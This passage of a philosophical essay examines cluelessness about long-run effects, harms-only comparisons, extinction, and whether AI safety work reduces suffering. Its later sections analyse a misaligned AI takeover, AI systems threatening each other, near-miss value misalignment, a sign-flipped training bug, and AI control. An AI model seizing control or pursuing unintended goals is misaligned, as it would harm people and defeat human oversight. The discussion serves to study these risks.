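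To defend the numbers, they describe how pessimistic someone would have to be to reject their conclusion. Suppose the expected number of future people is only 10¹⁴, the probability of a catastrophe from AI is only 0.001 percent, and $1 billion would remove only 0.001 percent of that risk. The spending would then save

10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives,

which is 0.001 lives per $100. On GiveWell's 2018 estimate, $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.022 lives, so bednets would win. Greaves and MacAskill find this combination of assumptions unreasonable. They also doubt that any reasonable credal set contains even one function that gives such a low figure, though they admit that this is less clear, and they call the whole issue contentious.

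All three assumptions in that calculation concern how much good the spending does, and none allows for the possibility that it does harm. With 10¹⁴ future people at stake, lowering the risk by 0.001 percentage points for $1 billion saves 100 lives per $100, and raising it by the same amount loses 100 lives per $100. The effect, good or bad, would be smaller than the benefit of bednets only if the $1 billion changed the risk by a net amount of less than about two in a billion. Because the stakes are so large, AI safety spending can easily matter more than bednets, but a small disagreement about whether it raises or lowers the risk can also change the estimate from an enormous benefit to an enormous harm.

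Safety research could raise the risk by speeding up the development of more capable systems, making companies complacent, or drawing talented people away from more useful work. DiGiovanni includes such possibilities in a numerical model of AI safety work, in which the work has positive value on some defensible estimates and negative value on others. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". But the comparison can be indeterminate without anyone insisting on that, because it takes only one reasonable probability function that makes harm more likely than success. Whether there is such a function is a matter of judgement, and neither side has a calculation that would settle it.

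### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Some defenders of longtermism, including MacAskill, have suggested that people should treat an action's unforeseen effects as cancelling out in expectation, since nobody knows whether those effects are good or bad on the whole. In the geoengineering example, this would fix v at 0 and restore a determinate answer. Greaves applies the same reasoning to helping an old lady across the road. Greaves and MacAskill accept it for trivial choices, such as where to shop, but they don't rely on it for philanthropy, where they think the intended effects make success more likely than failure.

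DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that it averages zero. People have some evidence about what they have missed, and it points both ways. The history of technology suggests that unforeseen effects are often harmful, but people may notice the risks of acting more readily than the risks of doing nothing, in which case the undiscovered considerations would tend to favour action. Nothing suggests that these two tendencies exactly cancel out. Each discovery is also evidence about what remains undiscovered. A policy-maker who had set v at 0 and then learned of an overlooked harm would have some reason to think the search had been missing harms, and so to lower v for whatever remains. People who have already had several such surprises can't assume that the remaining effects average zero.

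Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle that might seem to justify the assumption. It applies the reflection principle to people who expect only to become aware of more possibilities. Under this principle, their present credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to have afterwards. Someone who gives a 20 percent chance to weather that is neither sunny nor cloudy might expect to end up at 10 or 30 percent with equal probability, but shouldn't expect to end up higher on average. So a person can't predict that further discoveries will make an action look worse.

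But the principle doesn't imply that the catch-all has zero value, because someone who expects the surprises to be bad should already have lowered their estimate. It also doesn't pick out one function from a credal set, because each function can satisfy it separately while giving the catch-all a different value, as in White's coin example. The claim that unforeseen outcomes cancel out is therefore an additional and fairly strong assumption.

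### Whether intuition is better than chance

Lewis suggests, more modestly, that people's guesses about which action is better overall, however poor, should still beat chance. If they do, ignoring them seems wasteful.

Let r be the probability that a guess is right, and suppose that following a right guess gains 1 unit while following a wrong one loses c. The expected value of following the guess is r − c(1 − r). When r is 0.55 and c is 1, this is +0.1. If c is slightly higher, at 1.3, it falls to −0.035. The probability r may also be imprecise. If r ranges from 0.45 to 0.6 and c is 1, the expected value ranges from −0.1 to +0.2.

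DiGiovanni argues that intuition could do worse than chance, because intuitions respond to many things besides the truth, such as how vivid or popular an idea is, and nobody knows whether these influences push people towards the right answers about the far future. Intuitions are still evidence, but they have to be weighed with the other conflicting evidence, and they don't settle the question just because they are consulted last.

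Forecasting research offers only indirect evidence about how wide the range should be. Climate models from the 1980s closely matched later temperatures, and some population projections held up for decades, but these forecasts each tracked a single quantity whose main causes were well understood. Demographers, for example, can start from the fact that everyone who will be thirty in twenty years has already been born. Tetlock found that political forecasts lose their accuracy much sooner. Skilled forecasters have given estimates of the risks of AI that differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

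A donor also needs far more precision than forecasters' records support, because the donor must predict whether a particular gift will lower a 5 percent risk of catastrophe to 4.9999999 percent or raise it to 5.0000001 percent. Nobody has tested people's ability to predict such tiny differences, and the donor must then judge how much better or worse the resulting futures would be. Whether forecasters' skill extends to these tasks is again a matter of judgement.

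### The record of reversals

DiGiovanni also appeals to history. People who tried to improve the world on a large scale have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, so there are probably more to come. Greaves and MacAskill themselves give a good example, in which imagined longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without it occurring to them that the most valuable thing they could do was to help science develop sooner.

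A more recent case comes from animal welfare. In an online question session, *AMA* (2026), DiGiovanni suggests that many people once thought it clearly good to persuade others to eat less beef. But people who give up beef may eat chicken or fish instead, and producing the same amount of meat takes many more of these smaller animals, so persuading them may increase suffering. Early warnings about AI may also have backfired, by interesting people who went on to found AI companies.

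A discovery can also reverse a conclusion merely by making a good project look less good. Suppose a campaign persuades people to leave project B, where each person does 9 units of good, for project A, where each seems to do 10. Every recruit then seems to add 1 unit. If it turns out that each person on A does only 8, every recruit reduces the total by 1 unit, even though A is still worthwhile.

These examples don't show how often such reversals happen, because there is no matching count of the conclusions that survived scrutiny. A participant in the same session was not persuaded by them. In 2011, Nick Bostrom had named the "attention hazard", the danger of drawing attention to something harmful, and the participant remembered hearing someone argue in 2015 that MIRI, an early AI safety organisation, did more harm than good for this reason. If people were discussing the danger that early,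 it is a weak example of something nobody foresaw. DiGiovanni grants in *AMA* that clear reversals are harder to find among longtermist causes, and says this is because longtermists already tend to be very uncertain about the far future. That may be true, but it weakens the historical argument, since a shortage of reversals would then fit the theory as well as an abundance.

### Ordinary decisions and the train to Arbitraryland

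The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that unawareness is everywhere. Nobody has a precise model of what will follow from taking a job or moving house, yet people aren't clueless about such decisions. If coarse understanding makes actions incomparable, it should make these choices incomparable too.

DiGiovanni answers that unawareness matters only when a verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Someone eating a sandwich can't list everything that might happen, but understands food well enough to be confident that it won't be fatal, and has eaten thousands of sandwiches safely. They also just want lunch, and aren't trying to account for the sandwich's effects on distant centuries. Someone trying to do the most good for everyone who will ever live has neither an understanding of the mechanisms nor a record of success. This is a good reply to the charge that the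 argument leads to scepticism about everything, but it leaves open how coarse someone's understanding of the possible outcomes can be before it can't support a verdict.

Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, turns that question into a short story. Each station is a decision, and passengers should get off before the train reaches the country where people's preferences about the overall good are no better justified than the opposite preferences. The first decision is whether to press a button that is certain to make humanity extinct. The next two are whether to stop a superintelligent AI that wants to wipe out humanity and whether to stop a group of bioengineers with the same aim. A much later one is whether to try to persuade the US government to take the existential risks of nuclear weapons more seriously, which may be the first that resembles a choice somebody really faces.

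The later stations are harder because of an effect the story names after Smokey Bear, the mascot of American campaigns against forest fires. Putting out every small fire can make a forest more vulnerable to a large one. Similarly, people who lived through an attempt to destroy humanity might take more care afterwards. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent risk of later extinction without an attack. If an attack has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, stopping it lowers the total risk. But if it has a 2 percent chance, and survivors would cut the later risk from 20 to 18 percent, the total risk with the attack is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.18, or about 19.6 percent. Stopping the attack would then slightly raise the risk of extinction, though it would spare the attack's immediate victims.

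Buhler uses the early stations to reject what the essay calls unconditional cluelessness, the view that nobody could justifiably compare actions by their total consequences in any situation, even an imaginary one. DiGiovanni doesn't hold this view, and accepts that some comparisons might be possible with far more evidence and better models of the world. DiGiovanni argues instead for expansive cluelessness, which covers nearly every choice people face today. Buhler doesn't reject this view but asks why cluelessness should begin before every realistic station. A commenter questioned even the first step, because describing a button as certain to cause a catastrophe specifies its long-run consequences, which are never specified for real options. Buhler replied that stopping the hostile superintelligence involves some uncertainty and still seems clearly right.

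The guide in the story gets off well before the first realistic station, but can't say exactly where the border is. DiGiovanni's test defines the border by whether the verdict depends on arbitrary choices. To apply the test, one has to judge which ways of filling in the details are defensible, and Greaves and MacAskill dispute this in the case of AI.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, tries to replace some of this judgement with an estimate. In West's model, people may know all the relevant facts but lack the time to work out everything that follows from them. They can therefore put limits on their remaining unawareness and reduce it by thinking for longer. The model suits the beef example, since anyone could have worked out that people might switch to chicken. It helps less when facts are missing, as they were for the builders of Iceland's power plant.

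West and Buhler both wrote for a competition that the Effective Altruism Forum held in August 2026 for critiques of the unawareness argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays, and that the judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, who had all written in defence of cluelessness, so this is not an independent verdict. In his comments as a judge, Clifton said he thinks the boundaries of a credal set are "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice. If so, Greaves and MacAskill can't establish that every function on which AI safety work does harm lies outside the set, and DiGiovanni can't establish that any of them lies inside it.

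## What follows when only the harms of the future are counted

Someone whose range of probabilities is too wide for them to compare two actions by total value might still be able to compare them by future harm alone. They can do so only if the same action has the greater expected harm under every probability function in their credal set.

### Reasons for leaving out future good

People leave out future good because they think it matters less than suffering, because they expect the same amount of it whatever they do, or because they find it too uncertain to include. Only the belief that it matters less is a view about value.

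DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several versions of this suffering-focused view. (An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth.) Some versions accept an act that increases suffering only if it also produces a much greater amount of good, while others hold that no amount of good can make up for certain kinds of suffering. The best-known version is negative utilitarianism, which Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, defines as the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more ill-being, the negative part of welfare. The idea comes from remarks by Karl Popper, who later rejected that reading of them.

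Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, goes further and denies that positive welfare exists. He thinks people call an experience pleasant when it is less bad than usual, and reports that his own main feeling at moments of great success has been relief. If he is right, a comparison that counts only harms leaves nothing out. Most people would probably say that some of their experiences are better than neutral, and Knutsson admits he is unsure what more he could say to them.

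Someone who values happiness as much as they disvalue suffering might still leave happiness out of a comparison because they expect the same amount of it under either option. This prediction is sometimes reasonable. For example, two rules for housing farm animals may differ in how much the animals suffer but have almost no effect on how long civilisation lasts. The prediction fails for actions that change how many people will ever live, so the donor choosing between bednets and Make-A-Wish can't rely on it.

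Uncertainty is a weaker reason, because it affects harms too. Nobody knows how many beings will exist in a thousand years, whether digital minds will be able to suffer, or who will be in charge, and future suffering depends on all of these. Even present suffering is hard to measure. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. One gave chickens raised for meat a 3, and the other a −8.

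There is an argument that harms are nevertheless easier to deal with. DiGiovanni mentions the possibility that a truly utopian future requires many conditions to hold at once, while a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition. That may make terrible futures easier to describe, but it doesn't show which of today's actions would make them less likely. A person could also leave out whatever they can't compare, whether good or bad. This decision rule, known as bracketing, doesn't imply that suffering matters more than happiness.

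### When the harms give an answer

For each probability function P in the credal set, let G be the expected good from action A minus the expected good from action B. Let H be the expected harm from A minus the expected harm from B. The full comparison is then

EVₚ(A) − EVₚ(B) = G − H,

and leaving out the good reduces it to −H. The harms-only comparison is therefore determinate only if H has the same sign on every function. If H is always positive, A does more harm and B is better. If H is positive on some functions and negative on others, the comparison is indeterminate even for someone who cares about nothing except harm.

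| What the functions imply | G | H | Full difference (G − H) | Harms-only difference (−H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always does more harm | −10 to 10 | 1 to 3 | −13 to 9 | −3 to −1 |
| A may do more harm or less | −10 to 10 | −2 to 3 | −13 to 12 | −3 to 2 |
| Good and harm rise together | H + 1 | −5 to 5 | 1 | −5 to 5 |

In the top two rows, any value of G can occur with any value of H. When H runs from 1 to 3, leaving out future good settles the matter against A. All the disagreement was about the good, which a suffering-focused person has a moral reason to ignore. When H runs from −2 to 3, leaving out the good narrows the range from 25 units to 5 but doesn't settle the matter.

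Many suffering-focused people give happiness some weight. If they count each unit of harm w times as heavily as a unit of good, the difference in the same example becomes G − wH. With H between 1 and 3, this difference is at most 10 − w, so A is determinately worse once w is above 10. With H between −2 and 3, no value of w makes A determinately worse, because a larger w also gives more weight to the harm A might prevent.

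The bottom row shows that leaving out good can also remove a verdict. Suppose that a gift to charity A provides one unit of good now and may increase or decrease the future population, and that each extra life contains exactly as much good as harm. A is then better by 1 on every function, because the effects on population cancel out. A harms-only comparison leaves out the immediate benefit and the good in each extra life, so it depends entirely on whether the population will rise, which is unresolved.

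This result depends on good and harm nearly balancing. If each extra life held one and a half times as much good as harm, G would equal 1.5H + 1 and the full difference would run from −1.5 to 3.5, so the comparison would be indeterminate even with future good counted. With H between −5 and 5, A is determinately better only if the ratio of good to harm is between 0.8 and 1.2. Such cases may be rare, but they matter to people who leave out future good merely to simplify the problem, because they could discard an answer they already had. Someone who thinks future good has no value loses nothing, because on their view A was never determinately better.

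### The procreation asymmetry

The procreation asymmetry, a more widely held view, seems to support counting only harms without treating happiness as worthless. On this view, adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, but adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse, other things being equal. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, states a version about duties, on which we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones. Unlike negative utilitarianism, the asymmetry allows existing people's happiness to count in full. It also evaluates each new life as a whole. A negative utilitarian thinks that creating a happy person who will have one painful week adds harm, but someone who accepts only the asymmetry does not.

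The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry favours letting humanity die out, because if people stop having children, they avoid creating the few who would be miserable, and the happiness the others would have had counts for nothing. Mogensen replies that this argument assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing always add up to a bad thing, which people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny. He gives an example with numbers for how well each person's life goes, where a life below 0 isn't worth living.

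| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea lives alone | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The two modest lives are worth living, so by the asymmetry, adding them doesn't make things worse. The bottom outcome seems better than the middle one, since the same people exist and Csaba gains 4 while Beom-seok loses only 2. If Afryea living alone were better than the bottom outcome, it would also be better than the middle one, which the asymmetry rules out. So Afryea living alone isn't better than the bottom outcome, even though that outcome adds a life not worth living.

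John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because neutral additions can swallow up bad things. They can also swallow up good things. Suppose Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok comes into existence at 1. An outcome with both at 5 would be better, since the total would be higher and equally shared. But by the asymmetry, having both at 5 is no better than having Afryea alone at 5. So having Afryea at 6 and Beom-seok at 1 is also no better than having Afryea alone at 5, despite her gain.

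Broome takes greediness as a reason to reject the claim that extra good lives are neutral, while several of his critics keep the claim and accept the greediness. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends the asymmetry against a different objection, Jeff McMahan's appeal to the badness of extinction. The asymmetry can survive these objections and still be a poor way to reach a verdict. Someone who adopts it to escape from imprecise probabilities may end up with imprecise values, because two futures may be incomparable, with neither better nor worse than the other, even when their probabilities are known exactly. Thomas also finds many difficulties in extending the asymmetry to choices under uncertainty.

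### Splitting the harm into parts

For people who do compare actions by total harm, H is easier to examine one scenario at a time. Let δ be the probability of some scenario if they choose A, minus its probability if they choose B. Let k be the harm expected if the scenario happens, minus the harm expected if it doesn't. Then

H = δ × k + side effects,

where the side effects include every other way in which A changes the amount of harm. Suppose a war would bring 40 units of harm and its absence 10, so that k is 30. If A raises the probability of war from 20 to 25 percent, expected harm rises from 16 to 17.5 units. The increase of 1.5 is 0.05 × 30.

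The number k is easy to misjudge because what would happen instead of a terrible scenario may be nearly as bad or even worse. Someone trying to prevent such a scenario therefore needs to know that their work makes it less likely, that the scenario is worse than what would replace it, and that the side effects of the work don't outweigh the benefit.

Suppose a project lowers a scenario's probability by between 0.001 and 0.002, and k is between 100 and 1,000. Then δ × k is between −2 and −0.1, so the project reduces harm on every credence function. This remains true if side effects add or remove up to 0.05 units of harm. If side effects could add or remove up to 0.3 units, H could be as high as 0.2, and the project would no longer reduce harm on every function. Even without side effects, the project could add 0.4 units of harm if k could be as low as −200.

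### Human extinction on a harms-only count

Preventing human extinction is the best-known test of a harms-only comparison. Most people think extinction would be very bad. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2020) reports that the most common argument for making its prevention a global priority appeals to the vast number of good and happy lives that would never be lived. A harms-only comparison leaves those lives out but still counts the suffering that future people would undergo or cause.

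Let A be work that lowers the probability of extinction, so that δ is negative. If extinction ended all suffering, k would also be negative, because the suffering in the catastrophe itself would be tiny compared with the suffering that might follow survival. The product δ × k would then be positive, so preventing extinction would increase expected harm.

But human extinction wouldn't end all suffering. Mogensen points out that an engineered pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals. Knutsson argues that wild animals generally fare badly, partly because many species have large numbers of offspring that die young. Without humans, there would be room for more of these animals and nobody to help them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that humanity's main effect on wild animals so far has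 been to permanently reduce their numbers by destroying habitat. However, humans might take wildlife to other planets. A one-in-a-million chance of spreading it to a million planets like Earth would add as much expected suffering as one more Earth full of wild animals.

Other intelligent beings might also take humanity's place. Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which may be long enough for another technological species to evolve, and aliens might settle the parts of space that humans would have reached. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that such beings would probably share fewer of our considered values than our own descendants would, so people who expect a human future to be bad should expect theirs to be worse. That is a reasonable guess, but a civilisation with different values might also have less interest in creating conscious beings, and so cause less suffering.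 A new species on Earth might also not develop in time to reach space.

To see how much depends on this, set the suffering in a future with humans at 100 units and leave wild animals aside. Let p be the probability that another civilisation replaces humanity, and let x be the suffering it would cause as a multiple of the human amount. If we ignore the suffering of the extinction itself, then

k = 100 × p × x − 100.

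Extinction leads to more suffering than survival only if p × x is greater than 1. With a 50 percent chance of replacement, the other civilisation would have to cause more than twice as much suffering as humans would. If p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 and x from 0.5 to 3, k runs from −95 to +140, so the harms-only count favours neither extinction nor survival.

Work to prevent extinction also helps prevent smaller disasters, because most things that could kill everyone, such as pandemics and nuclear war, are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions and leave survivors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a disaster of that size could lead to worse values and a more reckless race to develop dangerous technology. They roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing such disasters is about half that of preventing extinction. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to promote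 international cooperation, which should make wars and arms races less likely. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that for someone with the most sceptical moral outlook, targeted work against extinction is probably "somewhat unexciting or neutral, with high uncertainty". They treat extinction caused by AI separately, because the AI systems might themselves spread through space.

### The world-destruction objection

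These facts don't fully answer the moral objection. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore seems to require the ruler to use it, although doing so would plainly be wicked. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar argument against his own moral theory in 1955.

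A defender can reply, as Mogensen does, that Smart's argument overlooks the suffering of non-human animals. But the objector can change the story so that the weapon destroys all sentient life and none can ever evolve again. Wild animals and aliens matter when deciding what to do in the real world, but appealing to them can't show that a moral theory gives the right answer in an imaginary case.

Knutsson's main reply is that ordinary utilitarianism has the same problem. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be slightly higher. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if everyone alive already has a wonderful life. Knutsson finds this at least as hard to accept as killing to prevent suffering, since we already think killing to prevent greater harm is sometimes justified, as when we put down a badly injured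 animal. Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, has granted that many common objections to it have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, and has looked for new ones that don't. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that his new examples have counterparts too.

This is a good reply to a utilitarian who uses the objection to defend ordinary utilitarianism, but it won't persuade someone who rejects both theories because both permit killing everyone. Such a person can still be suffering-focused, because the objection is aimed at theories on which only an act's effect on welfare can make it right. One can hold that suffering is the most important thing to reduce and also that killing people is wrong even when it would reduce suffering. The harms-only count then helps to rank the permissible options but cannot justify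 an impermissible one. Knutsson adds that people who want to reduce suffering have strong practical reasons to compromise with others and respect what they want, which counts against killing everyone even on a purely consequentialist view.

### Doubts about reducing suffering itself

If the harms-only count gives no clear answer about extinction, suffering-focused people could turn to work aimed directly at preventing the worst futures. In a guide written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation devoted to reducing s-risks, DiGiovanni acknowledges that cluelessness threatens this work too, and offers two responses. One is to look for conditions that might soon become permanent and would make terrible suffering more likely. People would then have to predict the effects of their actions only over the next few decades, until those conditions lock in. The other is to put future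 generations in a better position to reduce suffering, since they will know more about the dangers they face.

Looking for conditions that may soon become permanent makes δ easier to estimate, because the change in probability happens fairly soon. It helps much less with estimating k, and DiGiovanni accepts that it may be very hard to tell which permanent conditions would lead to more suffering. Helping future generations has a similar weakness, since it requires knowing what would help rather than hinder their efforts to reduce suffering. One suggestion in the guide is to promote norms against taking actions that risk immense suffering, but if only conscientious groups followed such norms, careless ones might gain influence.

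Jesse Clifton (2025), who came to see problems of this kind as decisive, announced in January that he was stepping down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk. For six years he had believed that reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world. But over the previous year or so he had become increasingly convinced that we are clueless about whether work to reduce s-risks increases or decreases expected total suffering. He thought it plausible that the same holds for efforts to improve total welfare.

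Clifton was already measuring the work by suffering alone, so leaving out future happiness couldn't have given him an answer. In the algebra above, his claim is that H is positive on some reasonable functions and negative on others. He moved part of his time to leading animal welfare grantmaking at Polaris Ventures because he thought his overall moral views were more likely to recommend it, though he wasn't confident that it avoided the problem of cluelessness. He has since developed the idea of bracketing with Kollin and colleagues. The essay *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* instead gives some weight to versions of consequentialism with a narrower scope.

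The other members of the center's conceptual research team, including DiGiovanni, had reached a view similar to Clifton's, though the rest of the staff and the board had not. The team's doubt that they could predict the effects of reducing s-risks is some evidence for that view, because they had built their careers on this work and had every reason to hope otherwise. But they had worked through the arguments together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent judgments would be.

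Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over as managing director and interim research director, said they took the arguments seriously but remained convinced that the center should keep working to reduce s-risks. They agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that people are probably unaware of many important considerations. They also acknowledged that the outcomes they want to prevent are unlikely to happen in any case.

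A low probability matters because it limits how large δ can be. Suppose a scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and a project removes a hundredth of that risk, so that δ is −0.00001. If the project also makes another scenario, a tenth as bad, more likely by one hundredth of a percentage point, the two effects cancel out. Neither Cook and Taylor nor Clifton offered a calculation to show whether the center's work avoids this problem. Cook and Taylor said they would use the change of leadership to refine the center's strategy in light of these concerns and of advances in AI.

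Their position would be easiest to defend for a scenario that people can foreseeably make less likely and that is clearly worse than what would replace it. A misaligned AI takeover and permanent rule by malevolent people both look like candidates, but in each case the sign of k depends on who or what would control the future instead.

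## Judging the harms of a misaligned AI takeover

In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over the future. Such a takeover might kill everyone alive, which is enough reason for most people to want to prevent it. Someone who compares actions by total suffering also has to ask whether the future after a takeover would contain more suffering than the future without one. In the formula H = δ × k + side effects, k is the difference in suffering between these two futures, and δ is a project's effect on the probability of a takeover.

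The harms-only count for human extinction doesn't apply to an AI takeover, because AI systems that had taken over would probably settle space. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy and raw materials.

### Suffering after a takeover

An AI in control of many star systems might need astronomical numbers of digital workers. DiGiovanni compares their position to slavery, where slaveholders mostly allowed suffering because they gave their victims no moral weight. Nobody knows whether digital workers could suffer, or how hard it would be to design capable ones that couldn't. If it is very easy, there may be no problem, but an AI that is indifferent to suffering has no reason to make even a small extra effort to prevent it.

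Before meeting alien civilisations, an AI might also try to predict their behaviour by simulating the evolution of intelligent life in detail. If the simulated animals were conscious, many generations of them would suffer from hunger, disease and predation. Preventing this suffering would take effort and could make the simulation less accurate.

If several AI systems with different goals share control, they may also threaten and fight each other. This could happen even if they would all prefer a deal to a destructive fight, since human governments still go to war though most of them have the same preference. The resulting suffering would depend partly on what the systems care about. A threat to torture people works only against a system that cares whether people are tortured, so there would be little reason to make one against an AI that wants only paperclips.

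All of this is speculative. If digital minds can't suffer, or if a single AI pursues a goal that requires few of them, a takeover could end nearly all suffering on Earth and create almost no new suffering.

### Suffering under human control

Humans have a poor record with animals. They have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. Cultivated meat may eventually end the demand for animal farming. But people could also spread suffering out of love for nature, by stocking other planets with wildlife or sending microbes to start evolution there. Few AI systems with unintended goals would aim to do this.

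Humans could exploit digital workers and run painful simulations for the same reasons an AI might. They might also create conscious minds for entertainment, such as characters in violent games. Some of the suffering might be deliberate, because many people feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. DiGiovanni suggests that this feeling has been too common throughout history to be a fluke, so it may well last. Deliberate suffering would be most extreme under malevolent rulers.

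However, most humans care about suffering to some extent. A civilisation that cares might accept less efficient workers or run fewer simulations to avoid it, and might help wild animals on Earth and elsewhere. But that depends on which human values prevail. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argue that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make today's moral blind spots permanent. They conclude that AI governance should prioritise preventing suffering and keep AI under responsible human control. Their argument also makes the sign of k harder to judge, because an AI that does what people want could still cause many of the harms people fear from an alien one.

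### Adding up the two sides

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik uses numerical estimates to compare a typical rogue AI with an AI that carries out human values. The units are arbitrary, and Tomasik calls the estimates made up.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker processes and other internal components | 20 | 30 |
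| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would find crazy | 10 | not listed |
| Finding ways to create more physical universe | 100 | 70 |
| Simulations that people want for their own sake | not listed | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | not listed | 15 |
| Wildlife, real and simulated | not listed | 3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not listed | −50 |
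| Total | 210 | 228.2 |

On these figures k is −18.2, so a takeover would lead to slightly less suffering, but that result is very fragile. If the simulations that people want for their own sake caused 50 units of suffering instead of 100, k would be +31.8. Tomasik also notes that an AI with a goal such as eliminating cancer would want less universe. The AI's 100 units in that row might then become 50 units of prevented suffering, which would lower k to −168.2. Nobody knows how to estimate either item, and each change is larger than the original difference between the columns.

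### Near misses

Tomasik's two columns leave out AI systems whose values are close to human ones but wrong in an important way. Such a near miss could be worse than either. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI pursuing one of them would cause suffering only as a by-product. But an AI trained to care about suffering has to represent it, and a mistake could lead it to produce suffering on purpose. DiGiovanni gives a small real example from OpenAI. Researchers there meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but because of a bug, it learned to produce as much of that text as it could.

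A reversed sign is the simplest such mistake and probably one of the easier ones to catch. A more realistic near miss might be an AI that fills space with minds it wrongly takes to be happy. But the reversed sign shows why even a remote possibility could matter. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and a reversed AI would create the maximum. If teaching AI systems to oppose suffering carries a two-in-a-million chance of that outcome, it adds twice as much expected suffering as the default future contains, which is more than it could prevent.

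If nobody tried to align AI systems with human values, near misses would be very rare, and if alignment succeeded completely there would be none. The risk of a near miss must therefore peak somewhere in between. Whether more alignment work raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak we are on, which nobody can measure. The average near miss also may not be worse than the average takeover by an alien AI. An AI with almost-human values might keep the human horror of torture, which an alien AI running painful experiments would lack. The main fear is of a few near misses that would be far worse than any other outcome.

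### Whether alignment work reduces suffering

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor 2017) discusses how AI far more capable than humans could either increase or reduce these risks, known as s-risks. Gloor later concluded that alignment work is probably good on downside-focused views, which in practice prioritize making bad futures less likely. He argued that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for the slightest gain, while a compassionate one would give up some efficiency to avoid doing so. And since an AI takeover would probably lead to space settlement, failing to prevent a takeover often means failing to prevent s-risks too.

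Gloor worried about near misses, and also that an AI's makers might lock in a definition of suffering that leaves out, say, insect-like digital minds. He judged alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if it largely ignores the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if it takes care to avoid them. He favoured AI systems that let people correct them, because this gives people longer to notice mistakes, and he thought early designs shouldn't try to encode the whole of human values. But he later wrote that it was hard to tell whether additional alignment work raises or lowers s-risks. AI companies will try to align their systems anyway, so it is unclear what the extra work should be compared with.

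An online discussion about whether AI safety work reduces s-risks more than it increases them centred on the same issue. One participant, who works in the field and declared a conflict of interest, compared alignment to darts. The bullseye is a future that people want, and some other parts of the board are terrible. Missing the board scores zero, since an AI with random goals would create hardly any minds. Better aim could make things worse if developers would otherwise miss the board. But the participant argued that they would hit it anyway, because they all want an AI that does what they intend and the obvious methods are good enough to hit the board somewhere. The participant concluded that near misses are already the default and that better aim brings the outcome closer to the future that people want.

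The person who had started the discussion doubted that bringing an AI's values closer to human values would help. Such an AI might take more interest in creating sentient beings, and other AI systems would have more to threaten it with. The two participants agreed that some research is safe on almost any view, such as research on how to prevent a sign error that makes an AI pursue the opposite of its intended goals. They disagreed about how much AI safety research is safe in this way.

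The dartboard argument is a good answer to the fear that alignment work creates near misses where there would have been none. But it doesn't show that outcomes improve steadily as AI gets closer to being aligned. If near misses lead to the worst outcomes, slight improvements in alignment could still do harm.

### DiGiovanni's model of AI control

Even if a takeover would be worse than what would happen instead, a project helps only if it makes a takeover less likely. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni tests this with an example about AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are misaligned. The example builds on a story about an altruist who takes up this work because it looks obviously good, but then worries about complacent companies and faster AI development. The altruist also worries that a race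 between developers might end in a war with new weapons of mass destruction, and that alien civilisations might then settle the space that Earth's would have reached.

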